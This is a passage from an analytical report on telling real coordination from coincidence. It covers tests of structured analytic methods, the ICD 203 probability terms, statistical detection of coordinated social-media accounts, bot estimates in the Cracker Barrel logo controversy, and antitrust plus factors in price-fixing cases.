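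The same paper reports a study of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. About two thirds weighed evidence on both sides without prompting, and only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone, so the bias Heuer set out to correct may be less common among analysts than he feared. Nine people relied only on contrary evidence, which is close to what he recommends. Only a third of them changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, compared with 98% of those who weighed both sides. That result is not encouraging for his advice, though nine people are too few to settle the matter.

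Other researchers have had similar results. Martha Whitesmith tested the method for her book *Cognitive Bias in Intelligence Analysis* (2020) and found that it did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the tendency to give information more or less weight depending on when it arrives. Dhami and colleagues describe an experiment by Maegherman and others with 191 law students. Training in the method made no difference to how the students searched for evidence or judged a suspect's guilt, and only about a third of the trained students said they had used the table.

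The newest test is the closest to Aldermere's situation, because it concerns experts hired by one side. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess an allegation of child sexual abuse. Each received a letter from the defense, the alleged victim's lawyer, or the court. Those working for the defense put more emphasis on evidence that undermined the allegation than those working for the alleged victim did. Heuer's method did not significantly change which evidence people emphasized or how credible they found the allegation. The comparison group was reminded to consider alternative explanations, as German courts require, so the experiment compared Heuer's method with a less structured form of the same idea. An investigator hired by Aldermere's chief executive may also favor the client's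 side, and Heuer's method is unlikely to prevent that.

### What defenders can answer

Heuer claimed less for the method than these experiments tried to measure. He wrote that no procedure guarantees a correct answer, and his was meant to improve the odds, leave a record of the reasoning, and help people who disagree find the exact clue they disagree about. The last two benefits could be valuable to a divided board even if the table made nobody more accurate.

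The experiments also left out much of what analysts do. In the British test, the analysts received all four explanations and all twelve clues, so the method could not help them think of an explanation they had missed. Helping analysts find missing explanations may be the method's most useful function. In the Aldermere case, the odds of a plot fell a long way once bad bookkeeping was added to the list of explanations.

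A weaker defense of the method is that many participants did not use it as taught. Only five of the 25 trained British analysts based their conclusion solely on inconsistent evidence. But giving working analysts half a day of training is a realistic trial, and a method that people don't follow after training has a practical problem.

Heuer partly answers the complaint about scoring. He lets analysts replace the plus and minus signs in each cell with the probability of seeing the clue if the explanation were true. The table then has everything a Bayesian calculation needs except the base rates.

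A 2017 review by Stephen Coulthart called the evidence for the method highly credible, but Mandel and colleagues reject this conclusion because the earlier studies were small and seldom measured accuracy. One of those studies, with 24 participants, found that the method reduced confirmation bias in people with no analysis experience but not in experienced analysts. On present evidence, Aldermere's board could reasonably use the table to list explanations and find the clues that separate them. It should then account for the base rates, which the table leaves out, and count the evidence both for and against each explanation.

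### Separating probability from confidence

In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies issued their mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. According to the National Intelligence University, the estimate used terms of confidence without explaining them. Congress demanded better practice in 2004, and rules followed in 2007. The current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), is a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, usually called ICD 203. It requires analysts to keep two things separate.

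Likelihood is how probable an event is, and the directive gives fixed terms for it. "Very unlikely" means 5–20%, "unlikely" 20–45%, "roughly even chance" 45–55%, "likely" 55–80% and "very likely" 80–95%, with "almost no chance" and "almost certain" at the two ends. Confidence is how well supported the judgment is, which depends on the logic, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analysts' understanding of the subject. One can be highly confident that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, but giving even odds that a stranger is lying may just reflect ignorance.

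Analysts must not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A hurried reader of "we have high confidence that an attack is likely" may take "high confidence" to mean that the attack is more than likely.

In the earlier example, the undisclosed payment raised the probability of covert coordination at Aldermere to 75%. Under the directive's rules, the adviser would write: "It is likely that someone covertly coordinated part of this crisis. Our confidence is low because the base rate and the weight of each clue are our own estimates." A board reading both sentences would know to look for more evidence before accusing anyone. In June 2022, an observer of the XZ mailing list could have reported, with low confidence, that a single operator was very unlikely. The confidence would have been low because nobody had checked the addresses, which would have been a reason to spend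 ten minutes checking them.

### From coordination to attribution

Even proof that one operator wrote as both Kumar and Ens would not show who that operator was. In *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (2022), a report for two European research centers that study propaganda and hybrid threats, James Pamment and Victoria Smith proposed sorting the evidence for such questions into three kinds. Technical evidence consists of digital traces, such as internet addresses and website registrations. Behavioral evidence covers how the operators work, including their habits and the techniques they share with known campaigns. Contextual evidence includes the content of the messages, the political situation and who stands to gain.

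The XZ case offers a little technical, behavioral and contextual evidence, but none of it identifies anyone. The only public technical clue to Tan's location that Securelist reports is a Singapore internet address belonging to a commercial service that hides where its users are. The behavioral evidence includes Tan's working hours. Tan made the malicious changes of February and March 2024 at times that did not match the earlier pattern, which could mean that a second person was using the account, that Tan was in a hurry, or that a team was sharing the work. The contextual evidence is more than two years of patient effort, which suggests an operator with money and staff, though this inference will weaken as AI agents become able to run invented identities cheaply.

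Agreement between the three kinds of evidence is convincing only if one person could not easily have faked them all. An operator can choose where an internet address appears to be, work at unusual hours and pick misleading names. If someone staged all of these, they count as only one piece of evidence. Securelist found the spread of apparent nationalities among the XZ identities, from Singapore or Malaysia to India and northern Europe, a little forced.

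Pamment and Smith also distinguish evidence that anyone can find from evidence that only private companies or governments hold. Aldermere would mostly have the first kind. The social media platform would have records of the devices and phone numbers that Aldermere's several hundred critics used to register, and Aldermere would have to ask the platform for help.

The framework also includes a legal and ethical assessment of whether the evidence justifies naming a culprit and what harm a mistake would do. BaFin needed this assessment before it filed complaints against two reporters. Aldermere's board can report the accounts without naming anyone, because a platform can remove a network of fake accounts before it knows who paid for them.

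## Detecting coordinated accounts in online data

Investigators who can't see a platform's private records look through public posts for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. The threshold for "too similar" is hard to set when thousands of people are reacting to the same news.

### From posts to groups

Most researchers follow roughly the same procedure. They first choose which actions to compare. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, use five: reposting the same posts, linking to the same websites, using the same hashtags, writing similar text, and reposting the same source within ten seconds. For each kind of action, they record how often each account used each item.

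They then calculate how similar each pair of accounts is. They give rare items more weight, because sharing an obscure link is stronger evidence of coordination than sharing a popular hashtag. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each count by ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Suppose 1,000 accounts are discussing Aldermere, 500 use the hashtag #Aldermere, and ten link to the same little-known blog. The hashtag has a weight of 1.1 and the link 4.6.

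We can picture each account's list of weighted counts as an arrow. The similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 0 if they have no items in common and 1 if they use the same items in the same proportions. If one account uses the hashtag three times and links to the blog once, and a second account does each once, their similarity is 0.93. If the second account instead links to a different, equally rare blog, the similarity is only 0.13.

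Finally, researchers choose a similarity threshold, usually by judgment, and connect the pairs of accounts that exceed it. They then search the resulting network for groups of accounts with many connections among themselves. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) point out in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* that the usual software will divide any network into groups, even a random one.

### Why most flagged accounts can be innocent

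Suppose 100,000 accounts mention a company and 1% of them are coordinated. A detector catches 90% of the coordinated accounts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 900 coordinated accounts and 4,950 uncoordinated ones, so only about 15% of the flagged accounts are coordinated. In terms of Bayes' rule, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 18, but the prior odds were 1 to 99.

Detecting every coordinated account would raise the share of flagged accounts that are actually coordinated only from 15% to 17%. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 0.5% instead would raise it to 65%. False positives are harder to avoid when comparing pairs of accounts, because 100,000 accounts form about 5 billion pairs. Even if every account acted independently, about 50 million pairs would have a p-value below 0.01.

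A detector's published accuracy can hide this problem. If half the accounts in a test are coordinated, about 95% of those the same detector flags are coordinated. Test data can also be unrepresentative in other ways. Chris Hays and others at MIT found that the high accuracy claimed for bot detectors reflects limits in their training data, according to MIT Sloan.

Bot detectors also look for automation, which is not the same as covert coordination. A newspaper that schedules its posts is using automation openly, while someone who types every post by hand under thirty false names is coordinating covertly without bots. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023) criticizes the use of "bot", "botnet" and several related words as synonyms.

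### A null model for shared content

Very active accounts tend to look alike. Two people who each use hundreds of hashtags about Cuban politics will probably both use the popular ones, often in similar proportions. Silva and colleagues therefore ask how similar two accounts would be by chance, given how much each of them posts and how popular each item is. Their method has six steps:

1. Keep only accounts and items with enough data. An account needs at least ten posts of the relevant kind, an item needs at least ten users, and each remaining account must have used at least ten of the remaining items.
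2. Count how often each account used each item.
3. Calculate the weighted similarity of each pair.
4. Work out how often chance would make two such accounts at least this similar.
5. Combine the results for reposts, hashtags and links into one number for each pair.
6. Combine the numbers for all of an account's pairs into one score, and rank the accounts.

The null model comes in at step 4. Imagine a list of every use of a hashtag, with the account in the left column and the hashtag in the right. Now shuffle the right column. Each account still posts as often as before and each hashtag is still as popular, but no account's choices have anything to do with another's. A full shuffle for every comparison would take too much computing, so Silva and colleagues approximate it with 100,000 random draws for each combination of activity levels. The p-value is then

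p = (1 + β) / (1 + 100,000)

where β is the number of draws in which the similarity was at least as high as the real one.

Silva and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of accounts from data on a Cuban influence operation. Both pairs had a similarity of about 0.74, but the p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair and above 0.9 for the more active pair, whose similarity was lower than chance would usually produce. Under the null model, the typical similarity of two equally active accounts rises from about 0.2 when each has used ten hashtags to more than 0.9 when each has used 500. Flagging every pair above 0.7 would therefore mostly flag very active accounts.

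The busy pair's high p-value means that their hashtags are no evidence of coordination, but the two accounts could still be coordinating in another way. A low p-value doesn't prove coordination. In a sample of roughly 800,000 connected pairs, fewer than 1% had a p-value below 0.01, and chance alone would produce about that many.

Silva and colleagues therefore combine evidence across actions and partners. For step 5, they tried two rules: keeping only the smallest p-value and multiplying all the p-values. If a pair has p-values of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.10 for reposts, hashtags and links, the smallest is 0.04 and the product is 0.0002. For step 6, they tried the same two rules and two ways of scoring an account by its position in the network of suspicious pairs. The two options for step 5 and four for step 6 gave eight variants.

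Henk Elffers made the mistake of multiplying p-values in the case of Lucia de Berk. Silva and colleagues also multiply p-values, but they use the product only to rank accounts and state that it is not a valid p-value. An account can still rank as more suspicious just because it has more partners, and therefore more p-values to multiply. An investigator could use the ranking to decide which accounts to examine first, but not to estimate how likely any of them is to be innocent.

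The researchers tested the eight variants on nine sets of Twitter data. Each set contained accounts that Twitter had attributed to a state's influence operation, along with ordinary accounts that had posted about related topics at the same time, which served as controls. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a variant ranks a randomly chosen account from the operation as more suspicious than a randomly chosen control account. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random ranking has an AUC of about 0.5.

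The best variant multiplied p-values at both steps and had an average AUC of about 0.75. Results varied widely between operations. Several variants separated one Venezuelan operation almost perfectly and reached 0.97 or 0.98 for the Cuban one. For one Iranian operation, six of the eight variants scored between 0.22 and 0.34, so they usually ranked the ordinary accounts as more suspicious than the state's. An investigator can't tell in advance whether the method will work well on a new case or fail as it did on the Iranian one.

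These scores also apply only to accounts with plenty of data. The nine sets contained about 152,000 accounts, but just under 10,000 passed the filters, and about half of those belonged to the operations. Coordinated accounts are probably much rarer in an ordinary online argument. At Aldermere, many of the critical accounts are only days old and may not have ten usable posts, in which case the method could not assess them.

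Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their null model ignores topics and communities. Two accounting enthusiasts who have never met might share the same obscure links about Aldermere's books, and the test could flag them. The model also ignores when people posted.

### Four ways to define a coincidence in time

Iannucci and colleagues instead test whether two accounts that acted on the same items did so unusually close together in time. For each shared item, they measure the average delay between one account's action and the other's, and compare it with the delay in 100 versions of the data with randomized times. They then combine the results for all shared items using Fisher's method, a standard way to merge several independent p-values into one.

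The answer depends on how they randomize the times, and they tried four null models:

| Null model | New times for each action | What can still look suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | Spread evenly over the whole period in which people took that kind of action | Daily routines, reactions to news, coordination |
| Uniform-account | Spread evenly over the period in which that account was active | Daily routines, reactions to news, coordination |
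| Account-activity | Same date, with the hour drawn from the account's habits on that weekday | Reactions to news, coordination |
| Item-virality | Drawn from the times at which all accounts acted on that item | Delays too short for the item's popularity to explain |

If two people share the article about Aldermere's bookkeeping at 8:02 and 8:05 on Thursday morning, the timing is a striking coincidence under either uniform model. It is less striking under the account-activity model if both usually post at breakfast, and unremarkable under the item-virality model if hundreds of others shared the article at the same time. Aldermere's investigator would need a model that accounts for both posting habits and the article's popularity, and none of the four does.

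A null model can also make real coordination look like coincidence. Many items in the data had only two users. For these items, the item-virality model can draw only from those two users' own times, so if each acted once, their p-value is always 1, even if a single operator controlled both accounts.

### When a group is too small to find

A pair of accounts may have an unremarkable p-value even if both belong to a coordinated group, because the evidence is spread over many pairs. A group of 100 accounts contains 4,950 pairs. If the accounts in each pair act slightly closer together in time than chance predicts, the combined evidence can be convincing, but the investigator doesn't know which 100 accounts to include.

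Iannucci and colleagues turned detecting coordinated accounts into a known mathematical problem. They give each pair of accounts the score −ln p − 1, which averages zero if the accounts are independent. The scores for n accounts fill an n × n table, and a coordinated group of k accounts forms a k × k block with a higher average score, μ, which they call the signal strength. Whether anyone can detect the block depends on n, k and μ.

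Detection is "impossible" if μ is below

min{ √(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1)), √2 × n/k² }

where "min" means the smaller of the two values. Below this boundary, every possible test makes too many errors. The probability that it raises a false alarm plus the probability that it misses a real group is at least 0.34. Detection is "easy" if μ is at least

min{ √n / (k − 1), √(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1)) }

Above this boundary, at least one of two fast tests works. The first adds up all the scores in the table. The second checks for a large block using the table's largest eigenvalue, which rises when many high scores lie among the same accounts.

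With 10,000 accounts and a coordinated group of 100, the impossible range ends at √(2 ln 100 / 99), which is about 0.31. The easy range starts at 100/99, or about 1.01. Detection is "hard" in between, where both fast tests fail. Over most of that range, an investigator could find the group by checking every possible set of 100 accounts, but there are about 10^242 such sets. (A better fast test may exist in parts of the hard range, since the known mathematics does not rule it out everywhere.)

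Larger groups are much easier to find. The table applies the same formulas to 10,000 accounts. The last column gives the median p-value for the group's pairs at the start of the easy range, under the distribution that Iannucci and colleagues assume.

| Size of group | Impossible below | Easy from | Median p-value where easy begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.63 | 3.45 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 1.01 | 0.25 |
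| 300 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.45 |

Three hundred accounts could therefore be detectable even if a typical pair had a p-value of 0.45, which is unremarkable on its own. With 30 accounts, the typical pair must already look suspicious for the group to be detectable. An operator who uses a few dozen accounts and varies their timing may leave too little evidence in the public data to detect.

The formulas simplify reality by assuming a single group with the same signal throughout, a known group size, a p-value for every pair, and independent scores. Real scores are not independent, because a person who posts at odd hours affects every pair that includes them. The formulas also address only whether a group exists, and identifying its members is at least as hard. Iannucci and colleagues could measure μ only because Twitter had already identified the accounts in each operation. An investigator at Aldermere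 would have no such list, but could still use the formulas to estimate what size of group a search would probably miss.

In theory, if accounts coordinate equally strongly in M independent kinds of action, combining the evidence from all of them lowers every boundary by a factor of √M, so four kinds halve it. The real gain was smaller because most operations didn't coordinate every kind of action. Pairs of accounts that shared any action did so in only 1.34 of the seven kinds on average.

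### Dense groups turn up almost everywhere

Iannucci and colleagues applied these methods to 26 influence operations, using hashtags, links, mentions, two kinds of replies and two kinds of reposts, which gave 199 networks. The posts were the same under every model, but the share of networks in the easy range changed with the definition of chance. It was 84% under the uniform-modality model and 81% under the uniform-account model, but only 54% under the account-activity model and 36% under the item-virality model.

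The ranges predicted success fairly well. The researchers scored each result with F1, which is 1 if a method returns exactly the operation's accounts and 0 if it returns none. In the easy range, their best method had a median F1 between 0.39 and 0.48, depending on the null model. In the other ranges, the median was at most 0.04. The best single combination of null model and action did better than all 20 earlier methods tested on the same operations. But even in the easy range, the method typically found only a little over a third of an operation's accounts, and the researchers had supplied the number to look for.

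They also searched each network for its densest group, then shuffled the scores 100 times to see whether chance would produce a group as dense. Under the account-activity model, the densest group was significantly denser than expected by chance in 190 of the 199 networks. Only 112 of them had a densest group that contained more of the operation's accounts than a random selection would be likely to. Of the 51 networks where detection should have been impossible, 47 still had a significantly dense group. When the researchers combined all the kinds of action, the groups their best method found consisted mostly of ordinary accounts.

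Members of a dense group do act together more than a random shuffle would predict, but the reason may be a shared hobby, time zone or favorite newspaper, or a football match. If someone shows Aldermere's board a diagram with a tight cluster of accounts, the board should ask how many such clusters the same software finds in discussions of an ordinary topic, such as the weather.

Oddly, the two crudest null models also recovered the operations best, although they fitted ordinary accounts worst. Iannucci and colleagues suspect that the test data explain this. The control accounts had at most 100 posts each, all from the operation's dates and hashtags, so their timing differs from the operation's for reasons unrelated to coordination. Twitter may also have caught only poorly hidden operations. If so, these methods would do worse against a careful operator than their scores suggest.

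### The states that seemed to cooperate

Comparison with control accounts can overturn a finding of coordination. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied about 120 million tweets from accounts that Twitter had linked to states. It reported "intentional, strategic interaction" among thirteen operations, each linked to a different state or pair of states, whose accounts had reposted, mentioned and answered one another. Cuban accounts, for example, had interacted 6,649 times with accounts from other operations.

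Wang and colleagues assumed what they needed to show, since they stated that they would treat every interaction between two state-backed accounts as coordinated. Cuba's 6,649 interactions were about 0.14% of its accounts' 4.8 million tweets, and that many could occur without coordination, because people who post about international politics sometimes answer one another. Wang and colleagues also found that in ten of the thirteen cases, interaction across operations followed a very different pattern over time from interaction within them, which they took as a sign of a separate strategy. But a world event that drew several states' accounts into the same argument could also produce that pattern.

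Pantè and colleagues repeated the inquiry with control accounts that had discussed the same topics at the same time. They gave each account a suspiciousness score for its interactions by multiplying the share of its reposts or replies that went to the other state's accounts by the share of that state's posts that it had reposted or answered. An account with 20 reposts, 10 of them from a campaign with 100 posts, scores 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. An account with 2,000 reposts, 10 of them from a campaign with 10,000 posts, scores 0.000005. They then tested whether the state-backed accounts tended to score higher than the control accounts, and made the same comparison for similarity in hashtags, links, reposts and text.

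In 197 tests, no pair of states showed a statistically significant difference. The p-values for Qatar's accounts and a joint Egyptian and Emirati operation were 0.49 for reposts and 0.44 for replies, although the two had looked closely connected. The lowest p-value among the pairs the paper lists as potentially coordinated was 0.39, for Armenia and Russia.

This removes the statistical support for the 2023 claim in the cases Pantè and colleagues could test, but does not prove that no states cooperated. The researchers had controls for only seven of the thirteen operations in the earlier paper, and none for Serbia, Turkey or Saudi Arabia. Some groups were also tiny, such as the 29 accounts from Qatar and 11 from Bangladesh, so the test could easily miss real cooperation.

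Aldermere's investigator could make the same kind of comparison by collecting accounts that reacted to a bookkeeping scandal at a similar company. If the critics of both companies are equally new, repetitive and quick to post, those features are not evidence of a plot against Aldermere. If 90% of Aldermere's critics opened their accounts that week, compared with 5% of the other company's, that would be hard to explain unless someone had created accounts in bulk.

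### Counting bots at Cracker Barrel

The restaurant chain Cracker Barrel faced a similar question in public. On August 19, 2025, it replaced a logo that showed an old man leaning on a barrel. Protest spread immediately, the share price fell, and a week later the company said it would bring back the old logo. Bloomberg Law's *Cracker Barrel Scraps New Logo After Social Media Backlash* (2025) quotes the company's message to customers: "We said we would listen, and we have."

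PeakMetrics and Cyabra, two firms that sell online monitoring, then published estimates of how much of the protest was inauthentic. PeakMetrics' figure of 44.5% appears earlier in this report.

| | PeakMetrics, first 24 hours | PeakMetrics, August 19 to September 5 | Cyabra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Posts on X | Posts on X | Profiles, mainly on X |
| Number | 52,000 | About 2 million | "Thousands" |
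| Label | Bot-like activity | Signs of automation | Fake |
| Share | 44.5% | 24% | 21% |

These numbers don't necessarily conflict. PeakMetrics counted posts and Cyabra counted profiles, and some accounts post far more than others. If 21 of every 100 profiles were fake and each posted three times as often as a real one, fake profiles would write 44% of the posts. The 44.5% figure also covers only the first day. Over the whole period the share was about half as large, so at least three quarters of the posts showed no sign of automation.

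The higher figure spread more widely. Carter (2025), in *The Scoop*, a column for public relations professionals, wrote that "about half of that social media outcry was fake." But PeakMetrics had said only that the posts showed signs of automation. It also named two of the human-run accounts that helped start the protest, @amuse and @PlanetOfMemes, and wrote that bots "did not originate the dissatisfaction."

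Neither firm's article gives an error rate, and the result depends heavily on it. A detector that catches 90% of automated posts but wrongly flags 20% of human ones would flag 24% of all posts even if only about 6% were automated. A comparison with other controversies would help, and the few available figures are not alarming. Cyabra's *American Eagle Sydney Sweeney Backlash Amplified by Fake TikTok Profiles* put the share of fake profiles at 15% in a dispute over a jeans advertisement, though on a different platform. Suspected bots were also common among the ordinary posts about the Workday outage.

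The evidence that bots drove the boycott is also weaker than it sounds. Gizmodo reports that only about 1,000 of the 52,000 early posts called for a boycott. PeakMetrics flagged 49% of these, hardly more than the 44.5% for all posts. It also found that 70% of the boycott posts used identical phrasing, which it called a clear marker of templated content. But boycott campaigns ask their supporters to repeat slogans, so identical wording could come from many separate people as well as from one operator. The accounts that posted the same message 10 to 20 times are better evidence of an artificial campaign, but a single angry person can also post something 20 times. An investigator would still have to show that several of these accounts had the same operator.

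Cyabra's *How Fake Profiles Amplified Cracker Barrel's $100M Logo Crisis* goes further and blames the fake profiles for a 10.5% fall in the share price, because their activity and the fall peaked on the same days. But the new logo could have caused both the posts and the fall, since investors had reason to sell if they thought real customers disliked it. Cyabra counted 3,268 responses from genuine profiles to the fake ones, in a discussion of about two million posts.

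Both firms had something to gain from reporting a large number. PeakMetrics ends its article by arguing that traditional monitoring tools are no longer enough, and Cyabra advises companies to consider partnerships with "authenticity detection services". Their figures may still be right, but the conflict of interest is a reason to want the list of flagged accounts and the detection method, so that someone with nothing to sell can check the figures.

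Some of Cracker Barrel's opponents acted openly. Fortune (2025) reports that the official account of Steak 'n Shake, a rival restaurant chain, called for Cracker Barrel's chief executive, Julie Felss Masino, to lose her job, and posted pictures of red hats with that demand. Steak 'n Shake's owner, Sardar Biglari, is an activist investor who had long fought Cracker Barrel's management. Aldermere's chief executive imagines a rival with the same aim, but Steak 'n Shake stated its aim publicly. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck and President Trump also criticized Cracker Barrel under their own names. PeakMetrics did not attribute the automated posts to any organization and found no evidence that a foreign state was involved.

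Cracker Barrel could learn more about its customers by counting how many came in to eat than by reading X. Durbin (2025), in *Cracker Barrel sees lower sales, weaker customer traffic ahead in coming year*, reports that restaurant traffic was down 1% before the announcement and 8% after it. Durbin (2026), in *Cracker Barrel CEO steps down a year after logo debacle*, adds that same-store restaurant sales fell 5% that fall and 7% in the quarter ending January 30, 2026. Shareholders voted in November 2025 to keep Masino, but the following July the company announced that she would leave. Real customers stopped coming, although automated posts may have persuaded some of them to stay away.

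## Parallel conduct and secret agreement in markets

Competition authorities tried to tell coordination from coincidence long before anyone looked for fake accounts. When one of two gas stations in a small town raises its price and the other matches it an hour later, the owners may have agreed on the price by phone, or the second owner may have read the first station's sign. Drivers pay the same either way, but under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, a secret agreement is a crime and copying the sign is legal.

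Firms can reach a cartel's prices just by copying each other. *Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law* (Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues, 2011) describes two hypothetical firms that can each make a product for $10 and would together earn the most by charging $25. They announce their prices publicly in every period. One firm tries $25 and loses all its customers to the other, but keeps trying until its rival also charges $25. If the first firm later cuts its price to $24.50 to win all the customers, the rival drops back to $10 for a long time before it tries $25 again. Eventually both stay at $25 without ever having spoken.

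### What the courts ask for

The US Supreme Court held in 1954 that this kind of parallel conduct does not prove a conspiracy on its own. Two later decisions made conspiracies harder to prove from indirect evidence. In *Matsushita* (1986), American television makers accused Japanese companies of conspiring to drive them out of business by selling below cost, and then to raise prices. The court said that a plaintiff who wants a trial must offer evidence that "tends to exclude the possibility" that the defendants acted independently. Conduct that fits competition as well as it fits conspiracy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not enough. The judges worried that a mistaken verdict would punish companies for charging low prices.

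In *Twombly* (2007), the court applied a similar test at the start of a lawsuit. The plaintiffs said that regional telephone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories and to obstruct new competitors. The court required a complaint to contain facts that make an agreement plausible, beyond parallel conduct and a bare claim of conspiracy. It reasoned that the cost of handing over documents would otherwise push innocent companies into settling. But those documents are often the best evidence of an agreement, and a plaintiff now needs some evidence before seeing them. Aldermere's board is in much the same position because it can't see its rival's correspondence.

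### Conduct that makes little sense without an agreement

Lawyers call the extra evidence "plus factors". Judges have recognized dozens of them, from secret meetings to unusually high profits, but have seldom said which are strong and which are weak. Kovacic and colleagues rank them by what they call strength, which is the likelihood ratio under another name. They call the strongest ones "super plus factors" and list seven:

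- Some firms cut production while prices and profits are high or rising, and so give up easy sales.
- Market shares or customers stay fixed while prices rise, although the firms have spare capacity and could take business from one another.
- Prices differ from what a reliable statistical model predicts, after the model has accounted for costs, demand and other innocent influences.
- A firm knows details of a rival's sales, output or stocks that the rival had every reason to keep private.
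- Firms transfer money or goods to one another without a business purpose.
- Several firms selling the same product stop rewarding their salespeople for winning market share and start rewarding them for keeping prices up.
- Firms jointly do something that only a dominant company could do alone, such as shutting a small competitor out of the market.

How much each factor counts depends on the market. Stable market shares are weak evidence of collusion among makers of linerboard, the outer layer of cardboard boxes, because their machines run day and night at a single speed. The type of buyer also matters. Drivers accept the posted price of gasoline, but a large manufacturer will play suppliers off against each other, perhaps by offering one of them a long contract at $22.50 when the going price is $25. If the price stays at $25 despite that pressure, the sellers are probably doing more than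 watching each other's prices. Only two companies made a certain form of vitamin A in the 1990s, and even they needed an explicit agreement to reach monopoly prices.

Kovacic and colleagues illustrate their ranking with a market where the probability of a cartel is 25% before counting any plus factors. The first and last rows below use their invented figures. The middle rows change one of the assumptions.

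| Plus factor | Seen in cartels | Seen without a cartel | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a cartel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales staff told to put price before volume | 15% | 0.1% | 150 | 98% |
| The same | 15% | 1% | 15 | 83% |
| The same | 15% | 5% | 3 | 50% |
| Stable market shares | 67% | 20% | 3.3 | 53% |

A super plus factor is therefore only as strong as the claim that innocent firms almost never behave that way. That claim usually comes from economic theory. Records of past cartels can't show how often innocent firms behave that way, as Kovacic and colleagues acknowledge, because the records leave out innocent firms and cartels that were never caught.

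At Aldermere, an equivalent would be a newspaper holding back a finished article until the short seller's report was ready. Reporters dread losing a scoop, so the delay would be hard to explain without an arrangement. It would also be suspicious if the short seller knew the publication date in advance, though a source could have leaked it.

The evidence needed to accuse someone depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If a false accusation does harm h₁ and missing a real plot does harm h₂, Kovacic and colleagues show that making an accusation does less expected harm than not making one only when the probability of guilt exceeds h₁/(h₁ + h₂). Requiring 90% certainty for a criminal conviction treats a wrongful conviction as nine times worse than a wrongful acquittal. If Aldermere's board thinks a false public accusation would be four times as harmful as missing a plot, it should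 wait until the probability of guilt exceeds 80%. The undisclosed payment in the earlier example raised the probability to 75%, which would justify further investigation but not a public accusation.

### Judging the clues together

In *Continental Ore* (1962), the Supreme Court told judges to look at a plaintiff's evidence as a whole. Leslie (2021) argues in *The Probative Synergy of Plus Factors in Price-Fixing Litigation* that lower courts often fail to do so. They discard each clue that does not exclude independent action by itself, without considering what the clues show together.

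Clues that are insufficient individually can together make a cartel likely. Suppose the initial probability of a cartel is 10%, and three independent clues each have a likelihood ratio of 3. Any one of them raises the probability only to 25%, which a judge could fairly call insufficient. All three together raise it to 75%.

Leslie's examples include *Williamson Oil*, in which tobacco wholesalers offered about twenty "plus factors" against cigarette makers. The appeal court applied the *Matsushita* test to each and concluded that the plaintiffs had not shown any of them. In *Blomkest*, a case about the fertilizer potash, executives at competing producers had phoned one another dozens of times to check prices on past sales. The plaintiffs also had evidence of a scheme to punish firms that undercut the others. The court ruled for the producers, six to five. Leslie thinks *Matsushita* should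 not govern such cases, because its tougher standard was meant for an implausible plot in which the conspirators would lose money for years, whereas ordinary price-fixing is profitable and fairly common.

Leslie further argues that plus factors strengthen one another, so that together they are stronger evidence than they would be if each were weighed separately and the results added up. That is often true. Phone calls between rivals become more suspicious if the callers used pay phones to hide them. But clues can also overlap, as the repeated phrase did at Aldermere. In *Valspar*, makers of the pigment titanium dioxide raised prices in parallel 31 times. If they were in the habit of following a price leader, the 31 increases are mostly evidence of that one habit. The plaintiffs also had a different kind of evidence, that the same companies sold pigment to each other below the market price.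 Considering the two together would have given a judge more reason to send the case to a jury.

### Whether communication should be the test

Louis Kaplow, a law professor at Harvard, thinks courts are wrong to focus on whether firms communicated. In *Direct versus Communications-Based Prohibitions on Price Fixing* (2011), he points out that customers lose the same amount whether firms raised prices after meeting in a hotel or by watching one another. He thinks the law should penalize coordinated high prices directly, whenever authorities can detect them reliably.

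His main objection to the current approach is what he calls the paradox of proof. In a market with fifty sellers and constantly changing products, coordination is hopeless, so secret meetings are unlikely. They become more likely as coordination gets easier, because they are then worth the risk. But when a market has two sellers, one standard product and public prices, the firms may not need to meet. A court that asks only whether they met should then acquit them, although customers are in the greatest danger in this market. Defendants can therefore argue that coordination in their industry is either very hard or very easy, since secret meetings are most likely between those extremes.

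The usual reply is that a court can't sensibly order a firm to ignore its rivals' prices. Kaplow answers that large fines would change what it is rational for firms to do. He admits that authorities could mistake honest price increases for coordinated ones and so discourage them, and that there is little evidence about how often firms succeed without talking. (Pricing algorithms raise the same problem.)

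Kaplow's proposal would not help Aldermere's board, because the board wants to know whether there was a secret plan, but his paradox does apply. The easier it is for critics to act alike without contact, the weaker their similar behavior is as evidence of contact. Hundreds of people can denounce a company on the day of a scandal without arranging it, but two directors are very unlikely to submit the same unusual resignation letter by accident.

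### The missing odd eighths

Statistical analysis has sometimes revealed arrangements that outsiders had not noticed. In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market made money from the spread, the gap between the price at which they bought a share and the higher price at which they sold it. They quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. With many dealers competing, one would expect odd-eighth quotes such as 20⅛ and 20⅜ to be about as common as even-eighth quotes such as 20¼ and 20½. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that odd eighths were virtually absent for 70 of 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks, including Apple. Without odd eighths, the spread can't be narrower than 25 cents.

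They tested several innocent explanations. Traders might stick to rounder prices to save time haggling, or the stocks might have differed in trading volume or other things that affect spreads. None of these explained the pattern.

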